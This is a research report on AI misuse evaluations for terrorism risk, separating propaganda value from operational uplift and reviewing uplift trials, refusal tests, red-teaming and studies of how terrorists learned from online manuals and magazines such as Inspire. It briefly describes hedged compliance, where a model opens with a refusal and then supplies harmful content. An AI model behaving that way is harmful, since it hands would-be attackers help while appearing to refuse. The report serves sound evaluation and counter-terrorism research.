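# Telling Propaganda Value from Operational Uplift in AI Misuse Evaluations

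## Two kinds of danger in an AI answer, and how misuse is tested

An AI misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone who intends to do harm. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, often before a model is released. They mostly test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Terrorism is one of the harms they consider. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) reports that terrorists were using AI for recruitment and attack planning by 2023.

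An AI answer can help with recruitment or with planning an attack. Operational uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the AI model than without it. Propaganda value is the power of content to recruit, encourage, confer prestige or spread fear, whether or not it works as instruction. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) drew this distinction in 2012 when it described how terrorists use the internet. It classed recruitment, radicalisation and incitement as propaganda, and listed training, planning and execution separately. Writing about AI often fails to separate the two. Broekaert and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of new technology, observe that analysts who call a technology a "force multiplier" have meant better planning, deadlier attacks, or more and slicker propaganda.

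A harmless example shows that propaganda value and operational uplift can occur separately. Suppose a woman wants to sail a small boat across a sea. A stirring speech about great sailors may make her more eager to go, but it won't make her a better sailor. A note telling her that she has misread the tide table won't inspire anyone, but it may save the voyage. An old navigator's memoir with good charts in the back can both inspire and help her, while a paragraph that says only that she needs a boat and courage does neither. A handsome chart with the rocks in the wrong place may win its publisher admirers, but anyone who follows it would be better off without it.

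### Uplift as a difference between two conditions

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a user beyond what conventional tools already allow. They write it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

The denominator is the baseline, which is what a person could achieve with ordinary means such as a search engine. A value of 1 means the model added nothing, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people could not do the task at all without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given someone an ability they did not have.

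Subtracting one success rate from the other is another way to compare the two conditions, and it can rank results differently from the ratio. A rise from 1 success in 100 attempts to 5 in 100 gives a ratio of 5 and a gain of four percentage points, while a rise from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100 gives a ratio of only 2 but a gain of forty points. Both calculations need the baseline success rate, which isn't in the text of the answer. Someone who reads only the answer can judge whether it is correct, detailed or frightening, but can only guess at its uplift.

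The baseline also depends on the person. Musheno (2026), in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place: money, training, materials, and helpers. AI may add rungs, but a state laboratory and a novice start at different heights and lack different things. The same advice can tell an expert nothing new, help a student, and be useless to a beginner without equipment.

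A large experiment shows how much an answer's appearance can differ from the uplift it gives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes how 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release AI model, while others had only public tools such as internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. They also judged that the instruction in the model-assisted plans reached expert level in 69 percent of chemical cases, 68 percent of radiological, 26 percent of nuclear and 19 percent of biological, all above the 10 percent threshold the researchers had set.

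The test for uplift was harder. On at least one measure of plan quality, the model had to produce a statistically significant gain over public tools of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started from scratch with it and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological field passed, although the chemical and radiological instruction had looked almost equally expert. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the radiological result is a difference between specialists' estimates.

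*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, apply it to any improvement in human performance from AI. The UK's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, which involves no human user.

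### What a model knows, what it will say, and what changes

The question "could this model help a terrorist?" combines three separate questions. Capability is whether the model can produce the correct information under any conditions. Disposition is whether it is willing to help with a harmful request. Uplift is whether the answer changes what the person can do. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse every request for it, while another may agree to everything and get the chemistry wrong. A model that is both able and willing may still provide only information that the user had already found through a search engine.

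Developers separate capability from disposition by testing at different stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by an industry body in December 2024, distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which testers run before adding safeguards, from safeguard evaluations, which they run afterwards. The order matters because an ordinary product may score low either because the model lacks the knowledge or because it declined to share it. Anthropic gives this reason, in its 2026 report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for taking several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which still refused occasionally even though Anthropic had removed its safeguards.

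Uplift also depends on the user, because users differ in what they can do with a flawed answer. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. A user can also fail with a correct answer, because much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions convey poorly.

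### The main kinds of test

The cheapest test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard scoring, usually by computer, so that testers can repeat it on every new model. Anthropic uses one made up of virology questions with images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. This is strong evidence of capability, but it doesn't show whether the released product would answer a malicious stranger, or what the stranger could then do. The expert average also isn't the baseline needed to measure uplift, because it compares the model with a person, whereas measuring uplift means comparing a person who has the model with the same person without it.

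Refusal tests measure a model's disposition. Testers send harmful requests to a model with its safeguards in place and calculate the refusal rate, the share of those requests that it declines. One complication is hedged compliance, in which an answer opens with a refusal or warning and then supplies the content. Another is that a test can mix different kinds of request. Heath describes XGuard, a 2025 benchmark whose 3,840 prompts cover recruitment, propaganda, tactical advice and attack instructions. A single failure rate for such a set would count writing a slogan and planning an attack as the same kind of failure. Few public tests are devoted to terrorism; the newest is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark of July 2026, announced in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. Heath also points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 treats extremism as a category of disallowed content,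 which is the kind of content refusal tests cover, while the big developers' frameworks for severe risks deal with weapons and cyberattacks and have no separate category for terrorism.

In red-teaming, specialists play the adversary, spending hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, and then judge what they got. Anthropic has its experts score uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The lowest score sets a baseline, but each expert has to imagine what someone could learn from those sources. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. The chemists disagreed widely, with two rating it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0. Vaccaro and colleagues object more broadly that most red-teaming stops as soon as harmful text appears, and that red-team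 reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could have done using ordinary tools.

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to a group with an AI model or a group with only ordinary resources, give both the same task, and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. Since researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, they often use a harmless substitute, called a proxy task. They also can't recruit terrorists as participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, points out that they therefore have to assume which traits of real attackers matter and find volunteers who share them.

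Trials also raise the problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores by making answers more fluent or longer, without improving the person's ability. This is a greater concern when graders mark a written plan than when they check whether people completed a practical task.

Studies of real cases don't need a proxy, because researchers can piece together what people actually did with AI from court papers, terrorist publications and company records. But these cases have no control group. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an Indian charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. The charge sheet alleges that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a device. If the allegation is right,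 a person planning violence turned to a chatbot for instruction, but we don't know how far he would have got with YouTube alone.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

One mistake is to count alarming text as capability. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) warns that money and attention spent on an imagined attack are not available for more likely ones. Public alarm can also grow through what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people hear a claim so often that it seems plausible, and so they repeat it. The paper cites a precedent from the early 2000s and the years after, when political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of terrorist cyberattacks, while terrorists were learning what they could do with knives and vehicles.

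The opposite mistake is to dismiss help because it is mundane. CSIS's list of ways AI could assist an attacker includes translation, itinerary planning and drafting documents, none of which would look frightening in a transcript. CSIS expects low-level actors to become modestly more competent, with few new feats of sophistication. It says small improvements still matter where lone attackers are already a serious risk or a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. Glazzard and colleagues see only limited evidence that AI has significantly improved terrorists' operational ability so far. Their history still gives sceptics reason to be careful. A chatbot that does paperwork is closer than one that designs a pathogen to the sort of tool they say terrorists prefer, which is cheap, reliable and easy to get.

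Propaganda may be just as serious a problem. Terrorists use violence to frighten people, win recruits and provoke governments, and Glazzard and colleagues note that they have been early adopters of communication technology since the newspapers of the nineteenth century. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the areas where AI matters most, because it makes translation, video and messages tailored to particular readers cheaper to produce. But CSIS also notes that most propaganda fails, and Musheno adds that a model can write it without supplying an audience that trusts the source. A persuasive-looking leaflet may persuade nobody, just as expert-looking instructions may leave a reader no more capable than before. An evaluator who counts the leaflet as uplift overstates the risk of an attack and still doesn't know whether the leaflet recruits anyone.

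## Why written instructions often fail to give skill

Terrorist groups circulated training manuals on paper for decades before they put them online. Since the 2000s, researchers have asked what readers learn from the online versions. Their findings matter for AI misuse evaluations because would-be attackers already have access to these manuals without a chatbot.

Early writers on the subject were impressed by how much training material was online. Gabriel Weimann wrote in 2006 that the internet had become an "online terrorism university" for people teaching themselves. Anne Stenersen disputed that phrase in *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008). She agreed that the training literature was vast, but argued that al-Qaeda had made few organised efforts to teach anyone with it. She called the internet a "resource bank" that self-radicalised sympathisers largely ran and used on their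 own. *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, by Conway, Parker and Looney, quotes her putting it more bluntly, that the internet was more like a "pre-school of jihad rather than a university".

### Techne and metis

In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Michael Kenney used the Greek terms techne and metis to explain why written instructions often fail to give skill. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which a writer can break into explicit steps and put on paper. It is the same everywhere, so a recruit can get it from a camp in Pakistan or from a file. Metis is practical know-how, which people build up gradually by doing, and it varies from place to place. A bread recipe is techne, while knowing by touch when the dough is ready, or knowing that your own oven runs hot, is metis. Metis includes most of what other writers call tacit knowledge, as well as knowledge of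 one's surroundings.

Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts, and he checked their accounts against court documents and news reports. He found that education did not reliably predict competence. Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, while the men who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier were petty criminals with better practical skills.

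Combat experience didn't carry over well either. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally wanted them to be pilots. In California they struggled to rent an apartment, let alone learn English and finish flight training. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 knew Spain well, and several had been drug traffickers, which gave them contacts and some practice at breaking the law unnoticed.

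These comparisons are suggestive, but Kenney chose the cases knowing how they had ended, and the attackers differed in many ways besides their practical knowledge. Two of the 2005 London bombers had also trained in Pakistan, so their success can't show what local knowledge does alone. Metis is also a broad category in these cases. It includes the ordinary competence in a foreign country that al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar lacked, and a chatbot could supply some of that by translating and explaining how to rent a flat. CSIS's list includes this sort of mundane help. Other kinds of metis, such as a steady hand or a sense that something has gone wrong, are much harder to get from text.

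Practice is the obvious remedy, but it is risky. Kenney points out that neighbours and police may notice a rehearsal, but that skipping rehearsal leads to mistakes police can also notice. Some militant trainers kept their courses secret by letting students fire a weapon only on the last day, which left the students with almost no practice.

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied the distinction to online training. He argues that militants can share a great deal of techne online, but that the internet is a poor way to pass on the experience and judgement that attacks require. Conway and colleagues quote his verdict that bomb-making guides are "more aspirational than operational". The summary of his longer study for the US Department of Justice, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), adds that terrorists learned mostly through hands-on training from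 other terrorists, and that even this training worked badly because secrecy kept novices away from experienced members.

Kenney also thought that al-Qaeda would probably have made more use of online training if it were valuable. This argument is weaker than the one from cases, because a group can neglect a useful tool. Anne Stenersen, in *'Bomb-making for Beginners'* (2013), noted research finding that well-run online courses can teach as well as classrooms. She thought that nobody in al-Qaeda's leadership was making a determined effort to run such courses, and that the threat from individual attackers would grow if jihadist groups ran them systematically.

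### Learning alone

In *A critical analysis of the role of the internet in the preparation* (2015), Donald Holbrook used four prosecution documents to examine a British case in which two men were imprisoned for preparing an attack. The men had no trouble finding instructions. They downloaded a very large collection of technical publications in one go, some by terrorist groups and others by hobbyists, academics and government agencies. Later they got an issue of *Inspire*, the English-language magazine of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, through a contact on Facebook.

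Then they began typing basic questions into a search engine. Holbrook thinks they either couldn't apply the material they had or weren't willing to read so much of it. The searches led them to pages by amateur enthusiasts with no link to terrorism. The men kept researching and experimenting, but when police searched the property, the residue from an apparent attempt to make an explosive was more than three weeks old.

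Holbrook contrasts this with how the propaganda described learning. *Inspire* promised readers that a sincere believer could do at home what recruits had once travelled abroad to learn. It also presented two failed attackers as successes because they had drawn media attention. Holbrook takes this to mean that taking part mattered more than the result.

The men did no better with advice on secrecy. They worried about surveillance and had a manual on avoiding it, yet they decorated their laptop with a jihadist flag and left months of journeys to Jewish neighbourhoods in their car's navigation system. Their manual's advice to stay silent under questioning does seem to have worked, but following it takes nerve, not practice with materials. After his arrest, one of the men stared at a fixed point and ignored every question.

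Holbrook warns against generalising from this one case. It also ended partly by luck, since police first came to the address about something unrelated to terrorism. The men had failed up to that day, but Holbrook allows that they might eventually have become capable of an attack.

Stenersen describes a similar difficulty in the United States. In 2004 and 2005 three men in Ohio collected jihadist training videos and manuals while preparing to fight American forces in Iraq. They still went looking for a trainer, and the former soldier they found was working undercover for the FBI. Stenersen infers that they couldn't absorb the material by themselves or judge its quality. One of them planned to train recruits with an instructional video that she considers too advanced for beginners. She adds that the video wouldn't have worked as recruitment either, because it was purely informative and lacked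 the emotional appeal of al-Qaeda's recruiting films. She thinks the manuals probably did encourage the group's leader, who was already radicalised when he downloaded them. In this report's terms, the manuals had some propaganda value for him but gave him little operational uplift.

### Learning from a teacher online

Al-Qaeda once taught techne and metis separately. Around 1999 and 2000, according to a senior member whom Stenersen cites, it taught future leaders some theory by letter and left practical skills to the camps and the front line. After 2001, travel to the camps became very risky. By 2011 the group's leaders were urging supporters in the West to attack where they lived, so those supporters would need to learn without attending a camp.

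Stenersen followed a beginners' course in explosives that began on the jihadist forum Shumukh al-Islam on 20 April 2011. A forum member calling himself Adnan Shukri posted lessons, set homework and answered questions, at first on behalf of a self-proclaimed expert. After two weeks, Shukri announced that the expert had lost his internet access and carried on alone. Shukri disappeared as well on 21 May, two lessons into the second part, and the organised course ended.

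By November members had opened the discussion 19,198 times, more than any other in its section of the forum. Only 58 members had posted in it by the time Shukri left. Nine of them had made more than ten comments each, and six submitted answers to the exam at the end of the first part. Stenersen estimates that ten or twenty people at most participated actively. She calls such courses extremely marginal but takes the interest seriously as a sign of demand.

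Neither the view count nor the smaller counts measure learning. One person can account for many views, and some views presumably came from researchers and police. The smaller counts may miss people who learned by reading without posting, and Stenersen couldn't see the private messages between students and teacher. Nobody knows who the students were, either. Even a perfect exam paper would have shown only that its writer had the techne.

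Stenersen is more interested in the course's contact between teacher and student than in its technical content. A patient researcher can find information without a forum, but less dedicated people often don't know where to start, and a course shows them. The course depended entirely on one or two instructors, and interest faded when they left. The forums were also slow to pass on skills from the battlefield. An instructional video on one weapon from the Iraq war reached them more than five years after insurgents there began developing the weapon.

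Stenersen's later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, draws a general distinction between self-study and interaction with other jihadists. Self-study is more common. Interaction is potentially powerful, but jihadists haven't fully exploited it. Interactive sessions seemed to become rarer on open platforms and have probably moved to encrypted apps, where researchers know little about them. She argues that written and filmed material became better at teaching over about ten years, which made self-study easier, especially for people acting alone. Judgements based on manuals from 2008 or 2010 may therefore understate the risk from later ones, although people using the better material must still practise alone.

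### Attackers who did learn this way

Some people have taught themselves well enough to carry out deadly attacks. Stenersen's examples include Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people, and Anders Behring Breivik, who attacked Oslo and a youth camp in July 2011. McVeigh took ideas from right-wing literature and experimented on an abandoned farm. Breivik claimed to have spent 200 hours studying instructions online and then two months on manufacture. Stenersen concludes that such a project takes high motivation, patience and intelligence as well as a recipe. Both men put in long practical work, which fits Kenney's account, but their cases also show that a determined person can sometimes get practice without a camp or a teacher and without attracting police attention.

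Jihadist magazines have also had an effect. Conway and colleagues report that most analysts trace the devices used in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing to a guide in *Inspire*. They also cite a 2014 statement by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about ten attacks planned in the UK since the magazine first appeared. People involved in at least seven of them had read it, and MI5 judged that it had "significantly enhanced the capability" of individuals in four. MI5 had evidence that academics lack, so its judgement is a serious objection to the view that online guides are mostly aspiration. But in at least three of the plots, people had read the magazine without, in MI5's view, becoming significantly more capable.

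*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) studied 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism offences in British courts or had died carrying out an attack in the UK, using news reports, court documents and other open sources covering 1990 to 2014. Of these people, 54 percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do, and for the period since 2012 the figure was 76 percent. While 32 percent had used online resources to prepare for an attack, only one in ten had used them to get past a specific obstacle in planning. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers had to record a "no" whenever the sources didn't mention a behaviour.

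One of their examples of overcoming an obstacle is the 2007 attack on London and Glasgow, because the attackers had researched techniques and bought components online. Kenney uses the same attack as an example of educated men who lacked the skill to make their bombs work. Both descriptions are accurate, because what the men learned online moved their plan forward but didn't give them that skill.

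Gill and colleagues found online learning more often where the task was harder. Among those who plotted attacks, the odds of having learned online were 3.34 times as high for people who used or planned to use explosive devices as for the others. The odds were 4.5 times as high for those aiming at government targets as for those aiming at civilians. The paper reports these results as "times more likely", which overstates them. If half of the plotters who didn't use or plan to use explosives had learned online, an odds ratio of 3.34 would mean that 77 percent of those who did had learned online, about one and a half times the share.

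The researchers explain the pattern by saying that people go online for what they can't get around them. That would also explain why, in their results, lone attackers learned online more often than cell members, who can pool their skills, although the paper's summary states the reverse. But people who learned online were also more likely to have met fellow extremists in person, so online learning didn't replace human contact. Among the plotters, those who had attended training camps were also more likely to have learned online. This makes it hard to credit the internet with whatever skill they had.

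In *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning* (2025), Schumann, Kenyon and Binder used better records, the confidential risk assessments that psychologists and probation officers wrote between 2010 and 2021 on 377 people convicted of terrorism or related offences in England and Wales. They sorted nearly all 377 people by their online activity.

| Internet use | People | Planned or committed an attack | Average capability rating |
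|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up attack methods or targets, usually along with ideology | 33 | 86% | 2.77 |
| Read only about ideology or extremist groups | 67 | 30% | 2.26 |
| Spread propaganda or talked with fellow extremists | 275 | 21% | 1.97 |

The assessors rated capability on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "significant". The three groups did not differ significantly in their commitment to the cause or their acceptance of violence. What people looked up was therefore a much better sign of attack planning than how extreme they were, and people who spread propaganda were the least likely to have planned an attack. This result is especially useful for telling propaganda from operational help.

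The result is weaker evidence that looking things up made people more capable. Someone who has already decided on an attack has a reason to research methods, and Schumann and colleagues make no causal claim. The higher capability rating was statistically significant only against the propaganda and discussion group. It lost significance when the researchers looked separately at people radicalised mainly online and at those who had also had face-to-face contact, though some of these groups were tiny. Another 48 people had looked up tactical information but were sorted into the bottom row because they had also posted or talked online. The measure also counts plans as well as attacks, and the authorities intercepted 78 of the 109 people in the sample who had planned or committed an attack.

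A 2022 report for the Ministry of Justice drew on the same records, which covered 490 people. One of the study's researchers wrote for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, that the analysis included 437 of them. The Independent quoted the report's finding that attackers radicalised mainly online were the least successful in plotting attacks, although attackers with online influences were more likely to use the internet for planning. Isolation may explain some of this, since a person who meets other extremists only online has nobody nearby to show him what to do.

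### What an interactive adviser might add

Daniel Levenson, in *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, compares terrorist learning to a collage. People who gained enough skill for a successful attack had often combined several ways of learning, and needed each new source to fill gaps the others had left. He therefore worries less about a purpose-built "Terrorist GPT" than about ordinary AI products answering a series of harmless-looking questions. He also describes "cyber coaching", in which an experienced person gives a distant student detailed feedback and encouragement, and suggests that AI could let one coach handle many more students. These are forecasts, and Levenson doubts that digital simulation will remove the need for real-world practice.

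A chatbot does resemble the teacher that the forum course lost. It can tell a beginner where to start, explain a passage he doesn't understand and answer at any hour, and it won't disappear after a month. But it has only the information the user types or shows it, and a novice may not notice the detail that matters. It can also be wrong, and users like the men in Ohio, who couldn't tell good material from bad, may not catch its mistakes. Holbrook's two men had plenty of instructions but kept searching for answers about the step they were on. Studies of manuals can't show whether a chatbot would have got them past it.

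## Why groups publish instructions: recruitment, morale and fear

A group can benefit from publishing instructions even when nobody learns a skill from them. Anarchists circulated explosives manuals in the late nineteenth century, and the Irish Volunteers ran a how-to section in their magazine in the 1920s. Reed and Ingram (2017) trace this history in *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah* and conclude that jihadist magazines were copying an old practice. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire* in the summer of 2010, and Islamic State launched *Rumiyah* in September 2016. Both were published in English, encouraged sympathisers to attack in the countries where they lived, and ran a section of instructions for doing so.

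### Instructions inside a larger argument

Reed and Ingram call the instructions "merely a bonus" to the rest of the magazine. As they describe it, the ninth issue of *Rumiyah* opens with an article about Muslims under attack, which condemns clerics who object to killing Christians. Next come a page of reasons to regard Jews and Christians as enemies, several religious essays, an article for wives, some history and a report of recent battles. The guide to an attack follows these. By then, a reader who has accepted the earlier pages believes that his people are in crisis, that outsiders caused it, and that only Islamic State has a solution. Reed and Ingram call this a "competitive system of meaning", and they think the instructions are of little use to the group unless the reader adopts it. Readers could find much of the technical material with a simple Google search anyway.

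Reed and Ingram give two more reasons. *Inspire*'s editor mocked Westerners for being terrified of the how-to section and judging the whole magazine by it, and said a fighter needed only faith and the simplest tools. The section also took up only a few pages in each issue, and Reed and Ingram argue that the editors would have given it far more space if they had thought it mattered most.

Neither reason is strong evidence that the instructions were only a bonus. The editor was writing propaganda, and mocking the enemy's fear reminds everyone of it. Page count is also a poor guide to importance. Conway and colleagues counted 34 guides in the first 15 issues of *Inspire*. One bomb-making guide ran to 15 pages, while the other bomb-making guides averaged two and a half. If the other kinds of guide were about as short, instruction filled roughly a tenth of the magazine's 980 pages. But more than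 a fifth of its roughly 2,000 images showed readers how to carry out a step, and that much work suggests the instructions were more than a bonus. Conway and colleagues conclude that *Inspire* was meant both to motivate its readers and to equip them.

### A model from health research

In their 2014 paper *Inspire Magazine*, Lemieux, Brachman and colleagues explain how the two aims fit together. They use the information, motivation and behavioural skills model, which the psychologists Jeffrey and William Fisher developed to explain why people do or don't protect themselves against HIV. According to the model, information alone rarely changes what people do. They must also be motivated, which depends on their own attitudes, what they think the people around them expect, and how threatened they feel. They also need the skills to act and the belief that they can succeed (self-efficacy). For example,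 a patient may know that her medicine works and badly want to get better, but still miss doses because she can't fit them into her day.

Lemieux and colleagues found all three elements in *Inspire*. Its editors provided information by quoting Western politicians and critics of American policy, which made their own account of the world look well supported. They provided motivation by presenting violence as a religious duty and a defence against attack, and by holding up dead fighters as examples. The how-to section, "Open Source Jihad", provided the skills. Lemieux and colleagues compare it to a doctor's advice to jog for half an hour four times a week, since "exercise more" is too vague to act on.

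The model's third element combines skill, which is what a person can do, with self-efficacy, which is what he believes he can do. An article can raise self-efficacy without raising skill. A beginner who reads a clear, friendly but useless guide may come away convinced that he can carry out an attack. He is then more likely to try something, although he is no more capable than before. The guide has had propaganda value without giving any operational uplift. A chatbot's answer could have the same effect, and an evaluator who graded the answer only for accuracy would miss that effect.

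Lemieux and colleagues studied the contents of *Inspire* and did not test its effect on readers. They expected to find the model's elements in the magazine, and many other recruiting publications with a practical section would probably fit the model too. Only experiments on persuasion could show whether reading the magazine changed anyone. The researchers warn against exaggerating its significance, because its readers were also watching videos and talking in forums and chatrooms.

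### How a how-to article works on people who never use it

A how-to article can make a group look competent. *Inspire*'s instructions carried bylines such as "The AQ Chef", "Dr Khateer" and "External Operations Reconnaissance Team". A reader who can't judge a technical procedure can still see that someone with a title wrote it and illustrated every step, and may conclude that the group has plenty of specialists. Lemieux and colleagues describe al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch as relatively small and embattled, and eager to look important.

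The article can also make violence seem within reach. Conway and colleagues found that the guides were written for beginners and played down how hard the tasks were. The best-known one was set in the reader's mother's kitchen. *Inspire* also offered both complicated and very simple attacks, so a reader who gave up on one guide could turn to another. Lemieux and colleagues point out that the magazine's instructional section never suggested forming a cell, and that the editors seemed to want to turn their readers' isolation into a strength.

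Instructions for attacks at home also removed an excuse for not taking part. In June 2010, shortly before the first issue of *Inspire*, a member of an English-language jihadist forum asked how he could help the fighters, since he had elderly parents to look after and couldn't go abroad. Another member could only point him to an essay by the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. *Inspire* gave people in his position something they could supposedly do at home. Kirke (2015), in *Violence and Political Myth*, finds that the magazine presents distant injustices as attacks on the reader himself, who must sacrifice his ordinary life to become a hero. The instructions give the reader a first step toward that role.

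It is less clear that published instructions win new supporters. Antonio Giustozzi of RUSI, a London research institute, says in The National's *Al Qaeda propaganda triggers fears of rise in lone wolf terror* (2025) that al-Qaeda usually approaches a candidate through social media or in person before trusting him with *Inspire*, and that the magazine is for people "already converted". If so, its instructions would do more to raise the morale of existing sympathisers than to recruit new ones.

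Outsiders also read the magazines. In 2012 the head of Russia's security service blamed al-Qaeda for a series of forest fires in Europe. Lemieux and colleagues think his suspicion came from an article in *Inspire*, but leave open whether he was right. If he was wrong, the article frightened a senior official and won al-Qaeda credit for the fires even though it hadn't helped anyone start them.

Instructions also let a group claim attacks that it didn't organise. After the Boston Marathon bombing, *Inspire*'s writers boasted that the magazine had inspired the bombers, and they later praised a New Yorker for following one of its guides. They got his name wrong, and police had arrested him before he finished a working device. The group could use the story whether or not the instructions had worked, as with the failed attackers whom Holbrook found *Inspire* celebrating.

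Publishing instructions can also damage a group's reputation. A forum member found one guide in *Inspire*'s second issue so unlike the thinking of a real fighter that he suspected the group's enemies had invented it. Osama bin Laden also disliked the article, according to a document that American forces found in his compound.

Most of these effects depend on the instructions being public and carrying the group's name. Unless the user publishes it, a chatbot's answer doesn't make al-Qaeda look competent, frighten a minister or give anyone an attack to claim. It can still make violence seem within reach to the person who asked.

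*From Inspire to Rumiyah* compares the tactics in both magazines with 166 plots and attacks by home-grown Islamist extremists in 14 Western democracies. If the magazines had mainly spread usable methods, their tactics might have turned up quickly in plots. Some did appear after publication, but often only much later, and the study concludes that the instructions did not resonate with readers when they were published. This is modest evidence, because a reader may keep a magazine for years, and a tactic can also spread through news of earlier attacks. For example, *Rumiyah*'s article on vehicle attacks came out in November 2016, four months after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice.

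Simple attacks are especially hard to classify. Reed and Ingram mention that analysts saw similarities between *Rumiyah*'s advice and the vehicle attacks in Berlin, London and Stockholm, but consider it problematic to draw a causal link. Drivers don't need a magazine to teach them this method, so if *Rumiyah* contributed anything, it was probably the idea of using a vehicle and the assurance that the attack would count as worthy.

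### Ambition and ability in al-Qaeda's weapons programme

The gap between a group's claims and its abilities is widest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a 2001 interview, bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Reevaluating Al-Qa'ida's Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities* finds no evidence that al-Qa'ida's nuclear effort went beyond talk.

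In *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, Salama and Hansell (2005) examined al-Qaeda's ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction separately from its ability to make them. They first reviewed reports, mostly uncorroborated, that the group had tried to buy or make such weapons. They then studied what its leaders wanted, using bin Laden's statements and accounts of a debate about the weapons in the group's ruling council. Finally, they assessed whether the production instructions in al-Qaeda's manuals and websites would work. The instructions showed a clear wish to harm Americans, but Salama and Hansell judged them incapable of teaching anyone to cause mass casualties.

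Libya's weapons programme was better equipped than al-Qaeda's. It had 120 chemical, 800 nuclear and 4,000 missile specialists, and Libya spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. When Libya gave up its weapons in 2003, it had 23 tons of mustard gas, some missiles, and almost no ability to produce nuclear or biological weapons. Journalists who searched an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan found stacks of photocopied manuals downloaded from the websites of American right-wing groups.

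A British case shows how instructions and a false alarm can spread fear without a weapon. In January 2003 police arrested six men in north London, and the authorities reported finding traces of the poison ricin in their flat. The news went around the world. The trial in 2005 revealed that laboratory tests had found no ricin and that the first reading had been a false positive. The suspects' recipes were translations of pages from a website maintained in California. The jury acquitted four of the suspects and convicted one man, who according to reports had planned to use poison but was far from being able to do so.

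Salama and Hansell conclude that al-Qaeda's leaders and media deliberately exaggerated the group's abilities to frighten enemies and raise its stature. Their evidence for the exaggeration is better than their evidence that it was deliberate, because a defective recipe could be either a bluff or an incompetent writer's honest mistake.

Public manuals are also a poor guide to a secret programme. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a sophisticated anthrax project that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, ran personally before September 2001. Poor instructions on a website show what a follower could learn there, and Zawahiri had no reason to post his best work. Salama and Hansell accept that the group fully intended to get such weapons, and they don't dismiss the threat. Harmouch (2026) reads a new wave of al-Qaeda statements and internal publications as a sign of renewed strategic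 intent among its senior leaders. Such documents are good evidence of the leaders' aims, but assessing their capabilities requires other sources.

### The 1999 memo

Western alarm about biological and chemical weapons may have influenced al-Qaeda. In a memo of 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief, Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. The memo was among the files on two computers from an al-Qaeda office that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in late 2001. The *Journal* reported on the files that December, and Cullison published a translation of the memo in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

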